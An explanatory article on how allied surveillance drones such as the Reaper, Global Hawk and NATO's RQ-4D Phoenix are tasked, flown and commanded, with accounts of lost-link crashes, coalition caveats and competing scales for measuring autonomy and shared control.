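# Autonomy and human control in allied military surveillance drones

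## How surveillance drones are flown, tasked and commanded

A surveillance drone is an unmanned military aircraft that collects intelligence with cameras, radar or radio receivers. The larger types stay airborne for most of a day or longer while a crew on the ground, often on another continent, controls them by satellite. The United States, its NATO allies and partners such as Australia and Japan use them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting information on places, forces and people and making it usable for commanders. Some of these aircraft also carry weapons, but surveillance takes up most of their flying. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a since-archived doctrine manual, puts ISR at more than 80 per cent of the missions of the Royal Air Force's armed Reaper.

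Air forces prefer the term "remotely piloted aircraft" to "drone". Deptula (2017), a retired general who once ran ISR for the US Air Force, objected in *Consolidating the Revolution* that "drone" suggests a degree of autonomy that the aircraft do not have. Staffing supports his objection. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a remotely piloted system needs at least as many personnel as a crewed aircraft, though most of them work far from the fighting. They fly the aircraft, direct its sensors, analyse what the sensors collect, and decide what to do with the result. Different people do each of these four jobs, and they sometimes work for different states.

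Two classes of aircraft matter most here, medium-altitude and high-altitude, and Deptula draws the line between them at about 30,000 feet. The medium-altitude class is chiefly the American Reaper and its relatives, including Britain's Protector. A Reaper has a 66-foot wingspan, cruises at 160 knots (about 185 mph), normally flies at 25,000 feet or lower and can stay up for around 18 hours, depending on its load. It carries daylight and infrared cameras, a laser for measuring range and marking targets, and a radar that can map the ground and pick out moving vehicles. The main camera looks at one area at a time. The high-altitude Global Hawk is much bigger, with a 131-foot wingspan. It is unarmed and jet-powered, cruises at about 360 mph above 50,000 feet, and can cover more than 10,000 miles in a flight of over 30 hours. Depending on the version, it carries cameras and signals receivers, or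 a large radar that tracks movement over a wide area. The US Navy's Triton and NATO's own fleet derive from it.

### From a request to a landing

A mission starts when a commander needs information, such as whether vehicles moved into a village overnight. Intelligence staff check whether anyone already has the answer. If nobody does, they turn the question into a formal ISR request. The UK Ministry of Defence discourages commanders from requesting a particular aircraft. They should instead describe what they need to know, because large drones are scarce and a flight already on the schedule can often supply the information.

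The request then competes with others at an air operations centre, the headquarters that plans the flying for a whole theatre. Its planners write the air tasking order, which lists the aircraft, their times and their tasks. For a drone, the order comes with special instructions that add detail on coordination and command, a reconnaissance annex that tasks the sensor operators, a separate order that tasks the intelligence analysts, and an airspace control order that sets rules for shared airspace. The system developed around crewed aircraft with shorter flights and is poorly suited to long drone sorties. One flight can run through several planning cycles and serve several headquarters in turn, so the ministry wanted clear procedures for passing control between them. Small army drones mostly bypass this process and get their tasks from the unit they support.

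Before take-off, the crew plans a route as a series of waypoints (map positions with heights) and stores a second route for emergencies. Weather can disrupt the plan in several places at once, because the runway, the target area and the satellite ground station may be in different countries.

Air forces divide the flying between two crews, an arrangement they call remote split operations. In *Flying the RPA mission*, an account from the US Air Force wing at Creech in Nevada, Clausen describes how a launch and recovery crew near the runway starts the aircraft and takes off by direct radio, which works only within line of sight. Once the drone has climbed high enough, this crew powers up its satellite terminal and hands over control to a mission crew in the United States. The ministry's manual gives a British example with a longer chain, in which a crew at home connects by fibre-optic cable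 to a satellite station in Germany, and from there by satellite to a Reaper that left a Mediterranean base to work over the Middle East. Deptula argues that the system is efficient because the aircraft never leave the theatre, and he claims three times the combat power from the same fleet. He was arguing for the Air Force's way of organising drones against the Army's, so that figure deserves some caution.

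Three people form the core of the mission crew. The pilot flies the aircraft and is responsible for its safety. The sensor operator points the camera, zooms it and switches between daylight and infrared. The mission intelligence coordinator tells them about threats, weather and terrain, and links them to the wider intelligence system. A wing operations centre finds relief crews and watches the weather, and the air operations centre can redirect the aircraft mid-flight. Crews work in shifts, so a single flight may need several of them.

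The camera's output goes on to processing, exploitation and dissemination (PED). Processing turns the raw signal into usable images or tracks, exploitation is the analysts' work of judging what they show, and dissemination gets the result to whoever asked for it. Clausen writes in an Air Force public affairs article that analysts watching the live feed can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun, but the article gives no error rate. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the practical problem is that sensors produce so much data that one system's analysts are overloaded while another's are underused, and allies often lack common software for sharing the load. In the worst case, somebody has to export files from one system by hand and carry them to another that has no connection to it.

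The finished product goes back to the commander who requested it, in the format he asked for. Headquarters staff commonly watch the live video, and American troops on the ground have had portable receivers for it since 2002. A commander may therefore see the raw pictures long before analysts have finished with them, and can act on them immediately. When the task ends, the mission crew flies the drone home and hands control back to the launch crew, who land it. If the task requires continuous cover, another aircraft will already have replaced it.

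### Stick and pedals, or waypoints and mouse

A Reaper's ground control station resembles a cockpit, with a stick, a throttle lever and pedals. In manual flight, it transmits each of the pilot's control movements to the aircraft as a command. A Global Hawk pilot has no stick or pedals and instead sets or changes waypoints with a keyboard and mouse. Computers calculate the flight path, move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft in trim.

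Deptula called the Global Hawk "virtually autonomous" and described its pilot as more "on the loop" than "in the loop", meaning that the pilot watches and can step in but need not start each action. He said one pilot could fly three of them at a time, though as of 2017 the Air Force had not yet tried to use that capability. *Platform Autonomy* (2015), an article by Besser, Göge and two colleagues for NATO's air power centre, describes aircraft of both classes as highly automated and "semi-autonomous" at most, because they follow a course that someone sets in advance or alters from the ground, and the operator makes the decisions. The dispute is mainly about what to call an aircraft that carries out a plan people wrote, and official definitions do not settle it.

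The two methods do not divide the fleets neatly, because a Reaper also has an autopilot and its pilots do not fly by hand for an entire 18-hour flight. More automation affects how well the pilot follows what the aircraft is doing at a given moment. The UK Ministry of Defence warned its weapons lawyers that a monitored aircraft may react quickly to its own inputs while the operator is "less aware of what the platform is doing".

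### Satellite delay and lost links

Traditional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up. A command takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the picture showing its result takes as long to return, so distance alone causes a lag of about half a second. Equipment adds more. *A Division of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a squadron commander in the early years of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller forerunner, put the lag at six seconds and said it was the only reason pilots in Nevada did not fly whole missions. That figure is too old to represent today's systems. A lag hardly matters in level cruise, but a pilot a few feet above a runway who sees each correction late will tend to over-correct, which is why the launch crew sat beside the airfield.

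Automatic landing removes most of the problem because the computer making the corrections is on board the aircraft. Munguia, in *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery, describes ground staff starting a Reaper with a portable control set and handing control to a distant crew, who taxi it and then supervise as the autopilot takes off and lands. She writes that the crew can intervene "immediately", though commands sent by satellite must still arrive after a delay. The change is well under way. O'Shea (2026), in *11th ATKS officially becomes part of 25th ATKW*, reports that the American squadron that used to teach manual take-off and landing to US and allied crews flew its last sorties by direct radio on 22 May 2025 and began flying combat missions by satellite from start to finish that October.

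Lower satellites would shorten the lag itself. In December 2022 General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, flew one controlled through satellites in low orbit, and early tests cut the delay "significantly", according to SatNews' *GA-ASI flight tests LEO SATCOM on MQ-9A* (2023). The manufacturer made this claim without giving a figure. Low orbits would also help in the far north, where coverage from the older satellites is poor.

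When a drone loses its link and commands stop arriving, it follows instructions already in its memory. Most types first try to regain contact by circling or climbing. After that, they may return to base or fly to a safe area where friendly forces can recover them. Planners have to keep these routes clear of other aircraft and update them during the mission. This behaviour is automated in the strict sense that its steps are fixed in advance, so how well it works depends on the last instructions the aircraft received.

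The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Reaper lost in the Middle East region on 6 May 2017 shows how a drone's stored route can fail to bring it home. The crew sends commands over an uplink and receives pictures and flight data over a downlink. Only the loss of the uplink triggers the stored route, which the Air Force calls the emergency mission. The launch crew had just taken over the aircraft for landing, and the pilot tried to replace the mission crew's stored route with a local one. The new route never reached the aircraft. Crews could tell that a transmission had succeeded only from a brief message on one screen. The pilot also switched off the satellite modem, a common habit that freed the mission crew for other work but removed the other way of reaching the drone. Then a second Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out the downlink.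 Without pictures or flight data, the crew followed procedure and cut the uplink so that the aircraft would fly its stored route home. Instead, it flew the old route away from the airfield, without enough fuel to finish it, and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a Reaper touched down normally under manual control at Kanoya, Japan, on 22 August 2023. The pilot pulled the throttle to idle, and three seconds later the uplink failed. The aircraft's lost-link program applied full power and took off again, as designed. Six seconds into the climb, the uplink returned and the pilot regained control with the throttle still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, the Reaper stalled, and the Air Force lost the $21.5 million aircraft. The crew had not followed standard practice, which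 was to push the throttle forward to match the program's setting or switch off the ground transmitter.

A Global Hawk crashed near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021 after similar confusion. The mission crew's workstation locked up and the aircraft headed home on a stored route, but it did not descend on schedule because the pilot failed to sever the ground link in time, according to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* (2022). CHIRP, a British charity that collects safety reports, says the aircraft then broke off its approach. The launch crew took over and sent it a new altitude instead of the new route it needed, and nobody noticed that it was about 4,000 feet too high. It overshot the runway and hit a field 6.8 miles beyond. Three crashes are too few to establish an accident rate, but all three happened around a handover between crews, when the software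 performed as programmed and people lost track of which instruction was in force.

### Who commands a drone in a coalition

Control of the aircraft is separate from authority over it, and in a coalition the two often belong to different states. NATO names several degrees of authority. Full command, which covers everything from discipline to deployment, exists only within a nation's own forces, so a state that contributes a drone always keeps full command of it. The state can grant a coalition commander operational control, the authority to direct assigned forces for a specific mission, usually within limits of time, place or function. The commander may delegate tactical control to a subordinate, who directs the detailed movements the task requires. A state grants these powers through a formal transfer of authority and can take them back.

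States also attach conditions, known as national caveats, to the aircraft they contribute. A caveat might keep an aircraft away from a particular border, rule out its use in support of air strikes, or restrict which allies may see its pictures. To enforce these limits, contributing states place officers in the coalition's air operations centre who can refuse a task on their government's behalf. Airmen call them "red card holders". The veto works best on tasks in the tasking order, which the officer can read in advance, and is much less effective at restricting pictures that have already gone out over a shared feed.

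In a hypothetical example, state A keeps its surveillance drone at an airfield in state B and has placed it under the operational control of a coalition commander from state C, but only for surveillance north of a certain river. The commander's staff put a fuel depot south of the river in the next day's order. A's representative refuses, so the commander must either persuade A's government to relax the caveat or find another country's aircraft. He then asks for surveillance of a road north of the river, and the representative agrees. A's launch crew launches the drone with B's permission, and A's pilot and sensor operator fly it and work the camera from their own country. Analysts from C find trucks in the video, and the commander decides what to do about them.

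Suppose country A's drone flies from a base in country B under a "surveillance only" caveat, and an allied commander sends his own jets to bomb a target that the drone's camera found. A dropped no bombs, but its drone contributed to the strike, and whether the caveat forbade that depends on how A's lawyers worded it. B's government controls the runway and the airspace above it, but may know little more about the drone's flight than when it left and returned.

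## How autonomy and shared control are measured

Deptula called the Global Hawk "virtually autonomous", while NATO's air power centre called it "semi-autonomous" at most, although both were describing the same aircraft following the same kind of stored route. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to replace such adjectives with numbers. Their scales disagree because some measure what the human still decides, some what the aircraft can do alone, and others how hard the task is. NATO's five-step scale for sharing drones between forces looks similar but measures access to the aircraft.

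### What the human still decides

The scale behind most later ones grew out of work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control a submersible's mechanical arms and sensors from a distance, and how the job changes with the degree of automation. Their ten levels divide a single decision between a human and a computer. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a book for NATO's transformation command, give the levels in the form usually cited from Sheridan's 1992 textbook:

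1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if he asks.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
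10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most in practice. If the human stays silent, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, so the human has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". From level 7 upward, the human learns of an action only after the computer has taken it, if at all. The numbers are only ranks, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3.

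A drone flight involves thousands of decisions, and this scale rates them one at a time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore scored four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone's computers might collect radar returns and move the control surfaces with almost no help, while the pilot chooses every destination. The same method works for analysts on the ground, whose software might sort thousands of images but leave them to judge what the images show.

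Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), working on spacecraft for NASA, went further, defining eight levels for each of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Some of the distinctions are very fine. At levels 3 and 4 of the "decide" step, the human and the computer both rank the options, but the human's ranking prevails at level 3 and the computer's at level 4. This detail makes the scale harder to use. Eight levels on four steps allow 4,096 different profiles, and Williams and Scharre point out that it is unclear how to treat a system that scores high on one step and low on another.

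### What the aircraft can do alone

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to know how well a drone does its job without moment-to-moment supervision. He distinguished this from intelligence by noting that his three-year-old daughter was much smarter than bacteria but less autonomous. His Autonomous Control Levels (2002) start with a remotely piloted vehicle at level 0. A level 1 aircraft carries out a mission planned in advance and has stored plans for aborting it. At level 2, it monitors its own condition and can switch to another stored plan or one that the crew uploads. At level 3, it can also cope with most control failures in flight, and at level 4 it can replan its own route when events require it. Levels 5 and 6 concern coordination with other vehicles. From level 7 to level 9, the aircraft has increasing information about the battle around it, and by level 9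 it can infer an enemy's strategy as part of a swarm. Level 10 is full autonomy.

The scale has eleven levels as Williams and Scharre reproduce it. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) counts nine levels but numbers them from 0 to 9, which would be ten, and puts full autonomy at 9. A "level 9" drone is therefore a member of a swarm in the first version and fully autonomous in the second, so a Clough score means little unless the reader knows which version it is based on.

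Clough's scale also favors drones that work in teams. Every level from 5 upward involves other vehicles, so a drone that works alone is unlikely to score above 4, however little help it needs. This makes the scale awkward to apply to surveillance, where one aircraft may watch one area for a day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried to bring the difficulty of the work into the measurement. From 2003 it ran a series of workshops with the armed services, other agencies and their contractors, and Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out the results. ALFUS scores a system on three axes:

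- **Human independence** covers how much of the sensing, analysis, planning, deciding and acting the system does for itself.
- **Mission complexity** rises with tight deadlines, demands for precision, adversaries and the need to work with others.
- **Environmental complexity** depends on such things as weather, terrain, obstacles and radio interference.

Huang and colleagues use the example of a washing machine to justify the two extra axes. It runs a whole cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because washing clothes in a steel drum is a simple task in a simple environment.

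Each axis score is a weighted average of detailed measurements, such as the percentage of a mission that the vehicle's own processors plan and carry out. The framework offers five reference levels for human independence alone: remote control, human lead, shared control, system lead and full autonomy. A programme may count anything between 45 and 55 per cent of the effort as shared control, or choose another range.

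The working group considered adding the three scores together but left open whether the total is useful. Very different systems can have the same total. A system that scores 5 on every axis totals 15, as does one that scores 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, and one that scores 7, 2 and 6. Huang and colleagues concede that a single index is probably an over-simplification.

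### "Automated" and "autonomous" in official use

Governments mostly classify systems as automated or autonomous instead of using ten levels, and they disagree on the boundary between the two. In its 2017 manual, the UK Ministry of Defence defined an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the output. It defined an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings and chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human may still be monitoring it. Its individual actions may be unpredictable even though its overall activity is predictable.

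Understanding intent is a very demanding requirement. Suppose a drone detects a storm, works out three ways around it and takes the one that keeps its radar on the target longest. It has chosen between alternatives without human input, but it does not understand why the commander cares about the target. On a strict reading of the British wording, the drone is still automated rather than autonomous. That reading puts almost every existing machine in the same category, including software whose individual choices nobody scripted. It also helps explain how the ministry could state that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that Britain did not intend to develop them.

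The ministry warned staff that manufacturers often call systems autonomous that the British forces would call automated. It told them to check each time, because British weapons policy and legal interpretation depended on the distinction. The wording had appeared in the doctrine note that the manual replaced, so it was already several years old in 2017. The ministry has since archived the manual too, so it is evidence only of the British position in 2017.

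Williams and Scharre publish a less demanding definition from a project of 19 nations, NATO and the European Union in 2013 and 2014. It defines autonomous functioning as the ability to complete a task without human intervention, through behaviour that results from a program's interaction with its surroundings. That behaviour must include at least one of several elements, such as problem solving, adapting to the unexpected or learning. Automated functions, by contrast, work with fixed inputs, rules and outputs. The definition applies only to functions, never to a whole machine, because a defence system always has people somewhere in it. Under this definition, the storm-dodging drone has an autonomous routing function, but most military systems labelled "autonomous" at the time would still count as automatic.

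Engineers sometimes set a similar threshold for autonomy in fewer words. In *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024) call a vehicle automatic if it follows preset waypoints and autonomous if it makes its own decisions based on its surroundings and current state. They reserve "intelligent" for a system that also learns. By these definitions, the storm-dodging drone would be autonomous and the ordinary Global Hawk mission would be automatic.

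NATO long avoided the question of how to measure autonomy. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, by 2017 the alliance had agreed only on definitions of "unmanned aircraft system" and "remotely piloted aircraft". NATO defines a remotely piloted aircraft as one whose pilot has trained to the same standards as the pilot of a crewed aircraft, regardless of how much the software does. Older editions of the NATO glossary had defined a drone as an unmanned vehicle that conducts its mission without guidance from an external source, which would have excluded the Reaper, but NATO had deleted that entry by 2014.

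In *Future Unmanned System Technologies*, a study for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Haider and Catarrasi (2016) found that NATO had no definition of an autonomous weapon. Its glossary mentioned "autonomous munitions" in another definition without explaining the phrase. Haider and Catarrasi proposed a set of tiers as a common baseline for separating automation from autonomy. An industry group that advises NATO had already tried this in 2004 with four levels: remotely controlled, automated, autonomous without learning, and autonomous with learning. It placed nearly all unmanned aircraft of the time in the lowest two levels.

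### Sharing a drone: the five levels of STANAG 4586

STANAG 4586 is a NATO standard for the links between drones and ground control stations, which lets one country's station work with another country's aircraft. Its five levels of interoperability describe how much of the aircraft a given user can reach:

| Level | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive sensor data indirectly | A headquarters gets images over a network from the owner's ground station |
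| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft | A patrol watches live video on a portable receiver |
| 3 | Control the sensors as well | An allied operator turns the camera while the owner's pilot flies |
| 4 | Control the flight, except launch and recovery | An allied crew takes over after the climb and hands back before landing |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery | An allied crew flies the whole sortie from its own station |

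These levels are independent of how much the aircraft does for itself. Allies may have level 5 access to a drone that a pilot steers by hand from take-off to landing, yet receive only finished images, at level 1, from one that plans its own route. The same aircraft can also be at several levels at once, because each user has their own level. A ship might turn the camera at level 3 while a headquarters ashore receives the pictures at level 1.

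The levels also do not specify who has permission to control a drone. A level 4 station can technically fly an ally's drone, but its crew still needs the owner's authorization. A report that a drone is "level 4" does not show how autonomous it is or whether anyone has handed over command.

### One flight, several scores

An imaginary flight shows how much the scales differ. An unarmed high-altitude drone spends 20 hours on a radar mission along a border. The autopilot follows a route that the crew drew by hand and stored before take-off. The radar scans a strip of ground that the sensor operator chose in advance, and software turns the echoes into tracks of moving vehicles. The pilot watches and uploads a new waypoint once, to avoid a storm. Analysts judge which tracks matter, and an allied headquarters receives the pictures over a network.

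| Scale | Score for the flight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In, on or out of the loop | On the loop | The pilot watches and can intervene |
| Sheridan's ten levels, steering | 7 of 10 | The autopilot turns without asking, and the pilot's screen shows the turn |
| Sheridan's ten levels, choice of route | 1 of 10 | The crew drew the route without help |
| Four functions | Acquiring high, analysing medium, choosing low, acting high | Software collects data and steers; people interpret and choose |
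| Clough's levels | 2, on a scale from 0 to 10 | The aircraft carries out stored or uploaded plans |
| NATO industry group | 2 of 4 | Its behaviour is pre-programmed |
| ALFUS | Independence medium; mission and environment low | It flies alone, on a simple task, in nearly empty airspace |
| STANAG 4586 | 1 for the allied headquarters | It receives pictures indirectly |

The flight scores 7 out of 10 on one scale and 2 on another, and both scores are defensible, so a manufacturer could advertise the 7 while a critic quoted the 2. An ALFUS total would give a third figure, which would depend on how the assessor weighted its parts. If an assessor gave the flight 5 for independence, 2 for mission and 1 for environment, the plain average would be (5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 2.7. Counting independence twice would raise it to (5 + 5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4, or about 3.3.

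Sheridan's and Clough's scales can also rank two aircraft in opposite orders. A newer drone might detect the storm itself and work out a new route, but wait for the pilot to approve it. On Sheridan's scale, its rerouting is at level 5, below the older drone's level 7 for steering. On Clough's, replanning a route on board is at level 4, well above the older drone's level 2. The rankings differ partly because the Sheridan scores refer to different decisions, turning at a waypoint for the older drone and choosing a route for the newer one. People who quote a headline figure rarely say which decision it covers.

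If a drone's radio link fails in both directions, the pilot cannot intervene and receives nothing from the aircraft, which resembles Sheridan's level 10. But the computer decides almost nothing, because the aircraft is only following a stored emergency route that people wrote beforehand.

### The dispute over levels

The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy had been a mistake. A task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies and, as Williams and Scharre report, found them of no use to designers. In its view, they focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operators work together. It also noted that a system can be at more than one level at the same stage of a mission. The board recommended that designers instead specify which mental tasks fall to people and which to the machine, how that division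 changes with the mission phase and level of command, and what they give up for each gain.

The 2023 Reaper crash at Kanoya, which involved mismatched throttle settings, fits the board's argument. A chart of who controlled the throttle in each phase might have helped people foresee the mismatch, but calling the aircraft "remotely piloted" or "semi-autonomous" would not have.

*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) reports that Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) consider discrete levels meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. They also warn that the whole team of people and machines suffers when its members do not understand what a highly autonomous system can do. A single number can encourage this misunderstanding, because a crew may assume that a "level 7" aircraft will handle every situation at level 7. In civil aviation, Newman (2020) also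 calls the phrase "levels of autonomy" unsound in *Coming to Terms*.

In a small test, Atyabi and colleagues used Clough's scale and two others to score three imaginary underwater vehicles, one fully autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one operated by a human. All three had the same mission, a trip through several waypoints with currents and obstacles in the way. They concluded that none of the scales truly brought out the differences between the vehicles. One scale, from the Draper Laboratory, gave all three identical scores because it measures what a vehicle can accomplish and ignores where the ability comes from. With a perfect radio link, a skilled operator can supply everything the software lacks. Ignoring the operator's contribution is a serious flaw in a scale for surveillance drones, which normally have a satellite link and a full crew.

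There are good reasons, mostly administrative, for keeping levels of autonomy. Huang and colleagues report that the American forces had struggled for years to find a common way to state their requirements. A service that orders a drone able to replan its own route has to describe that ability in terms the manufacturer and the testers will interpret the same way. Senior officials need a description short enough to use when making decisions. Lawyers and regulators also need categories, because some duties apply only to certain kinds of system. Williams and Scharre accept that simple scales are easy to write into policy and law, but add that they are ambiguous and don't refer to any particular function. The Defense Science Board's approach avoids that problem, but it gives contract writers no label to use.

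Much of the disagreement goes away if the category describes one function in one phase of flight. A buyer can order, a tester can check and a lawyer can assess a statement such as "The aircraft may change its route without approval while it has a link", but not "The aircraft is level 6". Scales that score functions separately come close to the first kind of statement, but they produce long tables that few ministers will read. The critics' objection to giving a whole aircraft one number still holds, and ALFUS's developers concede part of it.

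### Judging autonomy from behaviour

The scales described so far require knowledge of a system's design, which its owner may keep secret. Some researchers have tried instead to measure what the machine does. Pittman describes a method by Meakin (2021) that counts how often the surroundings change and how often a supervisor intervenes. The score is proportional to the number of changes minus the number of interventions, divided by the number of changes. If conditions change 20 times during a flight and the supervisor intervenes five times, the ratio is (20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.75. Anyone with the control station's records can easily calculate this. But, as with the washing machine, a simple device can score highly. An ordinary autopilot that corrects for four shifts in the wind on a quiet flight with no interventions gets a perfect 1.

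Pittman's measure is meant for an outsider with no records, such as a force that meets an unknown drone. An observer would write down the machine's actions as a sequence and compare it with a table of how a human would perform them. A left turn, for example, has a speed, a duration and an angle. The measure is the edit distance between the two sequences, meaning the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. The observer would then convert this distance into one of the five levels used for self-driving cars. A score below 2 is level 1, and a score from 5 to 5.9 is level 5. The result is a minimum level of autonomy, since the observer cannot know what else the machine could have done.

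This method is still a theoretical proposal. Its sample table describes turning as a car might do it, and aircraft would need their own tables. A more basic problem is that the method treats behaviour unlike a human's as a sign of autonomy. A Global Hawk holding a stored course for hours flies more steadily than a human pilot could, but people planned the whole course. An outside observer also cannot tell whether a sudden turn came from onboard software or from a pilot on another continent who had just sent a new waypoint.

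## NATO's jointly owned drones at Sigonella

NATO itself owns five surveillance drones. They usually fly long radar missions on stored routes and supply the results to several allies, much like the imaginary border flight scored above. The aircraft are RQ-4D Phoenixes, which are unarmed, related to the American Global Hawk, and based at Sigonella, an Italian air base in Sicily. The NATO Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Force (NISRF), called the Alliance Ground Surveillance Force until September 2023, flies them. Most other drones in NATO operations belong to individual states, which can recall them. No state can recall the Phoenixes, but several have a say over the fleet that the other allies lack.

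### A stored route from take-off to landing

The force's own pilots first flew a Phoenix from Sigonella on 4 June 2020. Janes' *NATO begins Phoenix familiarisation and training flights* quotes NATO's statement that they controlled it "via a pre-programmed flight path" from take-off until landing. *Phoenix Soars Over Sigonella For First Flight*, from the US military's media service DVIDS, says the pilots controlled the aircraft throughout. The two accounts are compatible, because the pilots stayed at their screens during the nine-hour flight while software followed the route.

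According to The War Zone's 2022 report *Inside The NATO Alliance's RQ-4D "Phoenix" Drone Operations*, the pilot sends the drone new waypoints from a point-and-click display like a desktop computer's, as on other Global Hawks.

These commands travel by satellite. *The Phoenix has risen* (2020), an article from the NCI Agency, the NATO body that runs the alliance's communications, describes three satellite systems. Commercial satellites carry the large volume of sensor data. A second network relays the voices of air traffic controllers to the pilots in Sicily, so that controllers can talk to them as if they were on board. The third is a military radio link that the crew can fall back on if something goes wrong or the flight path has to change. Its data rate is very low, but it is enough to command both the aircraft and its sensors.

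Published accounts describe a crew that can redirect the Phoenix and its radar in flight, but they do not describe the aircraft choosing a new route for itself. That would put it at about level 2 on Clough's scale. NATO's public description of the force (NATO, 2025) uses the word "autonomously" for what the radar allows it to do, but the word seems to mean there that NATO can collect the data without borrowing another aircraft.

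### One radar, two modes

The Phoenix's main sensor is a radar that points sideways and down at the ground. It has several modes but mostly uses two. Synthetic aperture mode produces still images similar to photographs, even through cloud and at night. Moving-target mode shows moving vehicles over a wide area.

Synthetic aperture mode lets the Phoenix's radar capture finer detail than its antenna could otherwise provide. A radar beam spreads with distance, at an angle roughly equal to the wavelength divided by the length of the antenna. The Phoenix's radar works in the X band, at a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. Assuming an antenna 1.5 metres long, the beam would be 4 kilometres wide at a range of 200 kilometres, far too wide to pick out a tank. The radar therefore records echoes from the same patch of ground at many points along the drone's flight, and a computer combines them as if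 one much longer antenna had received them. The drone must fly a distance equal to the wavelength times the range, divided by twice the resolution required. For a resolution of one metre at 200 kilometres, that is 0.03 × 200,000 ÷ 2, or 3,000 metres, which a Phoenix at its listed speed of 575 kilometres an hour covers in about 19 seconds.

Moving-target mode uses the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren. An echo from a lorry driving towards the radar at 36 kilometres an hour returns at a frequency about 670 hertz higher than the transmitted signal. Software corrects for the aircraft's own movement and displays the remaining shifts as dots. A German analyst on the 2020 flight told DVIDS that his job was to interpret these "blinking dots". A lorry disappears from the display when it parks, and may not appear if it is driving at right angles to the beam. Analysts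 therefore need both modes, because they use images to find parked vehicles and tracks to see where a column is going.

The radar dots do not show who is driving. Stewart (2020), the American general then in command of the force, wrote in *Alliance Ground Surveillance Force* that it would pass reports of movement to other allied assets able to identify "unknown or hostile movers" by sight. A commander who acted on the radar track alone would lack that identification.

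The Earth's curvature also limits the view. From 60,000 feet, the radar horizon is about 300 nautical miles away. The radar's true range is secret, but The War Zone cites open sources that suggest performance falls off beyond 270 nautical miles. NATO stopped flying surveillance aircraft over Ukraine just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and its drones have since had to observe the country from its borders and the Black Sea. The War Zone judged that the fighting around Kharkiv and in the Donbas was probably very hard to follow from there.

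### From fifteen buyers to all the allies

Fifteen states bought the system: the United States, Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Slovakia, Slovenia, Denmark, Norway, Luxembourg and the three Baltic states. In February 2012, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, agreed that all members would share the running costs. Britain and France could cover part of their share by making their own surveillance aircraft available. In May 2012, a NATO agency signed the contract with the American manufacturer Northrop Grumman on behalf of the fifteen buyers. On 31 March 2022, the fifteen handed the system over to all NATO members and to the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, which maintains it.

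Orders come from the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, in coordination with Allied Air Command at Ramstein in Germany. IRIA's *NATO drones providing critical intelligence to Alliance to deter enemies* states that Ramstein controls the flights, but according to NATO, the pilots and mission planners are at Sigonella. The article's claim may come from confusing the headquarters that helps task the aircraft with the crews that fly them.

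Stewart counted members of 18 national forces among the crews in 2020, so at least three countries had sent people to operate aircraft they had not bought. Canada was one of the non-buying countries that supplied pilots. In 2022, the force had just under 400 people at Sigonella out of an authorised 599, and about 20 trained pilots. Germany had sent 88 people, three of them pilots, and wanted to train 14 pilots in all.

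Analysts at Sigonella turn the radar data into reports and combine it with material that member states send from their own aircraft and other sources. They publish the reports on NATO's secure network. A general at Allied Air Command told IRIA that the final products went to all 31 countries then in the alliance. The recipients decide how to use them, which can include choosing targets. According to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO RQ-4D force enhances interoperability and data integration during Ramstein Flag* (2024), the force's intelligence helped allied units prioritise their target lists at an exercise in Greece.

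### Who can refuse

In other coalitions, states that lend aircraft can veto their use in a mission, a power known as the red card. No state obviously holds that power at Sigonella, because the aircraft are jointly owned. But states lend staff to the force and keep full command of them, so Germany could in principle order its staff not to take part in a mission. Based on the 2022 figures, that would have removed more than a fifth of the force but only three of its roughly 20 pilots. The flight could probably still have gone ahead, with fewer analysts to interpret the results.

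Italy is better placed to stop a flight because it controls the runway. Sigonella is under Italian military and administrative control, even though it also houses a large American contingent with its own Global Hawks.

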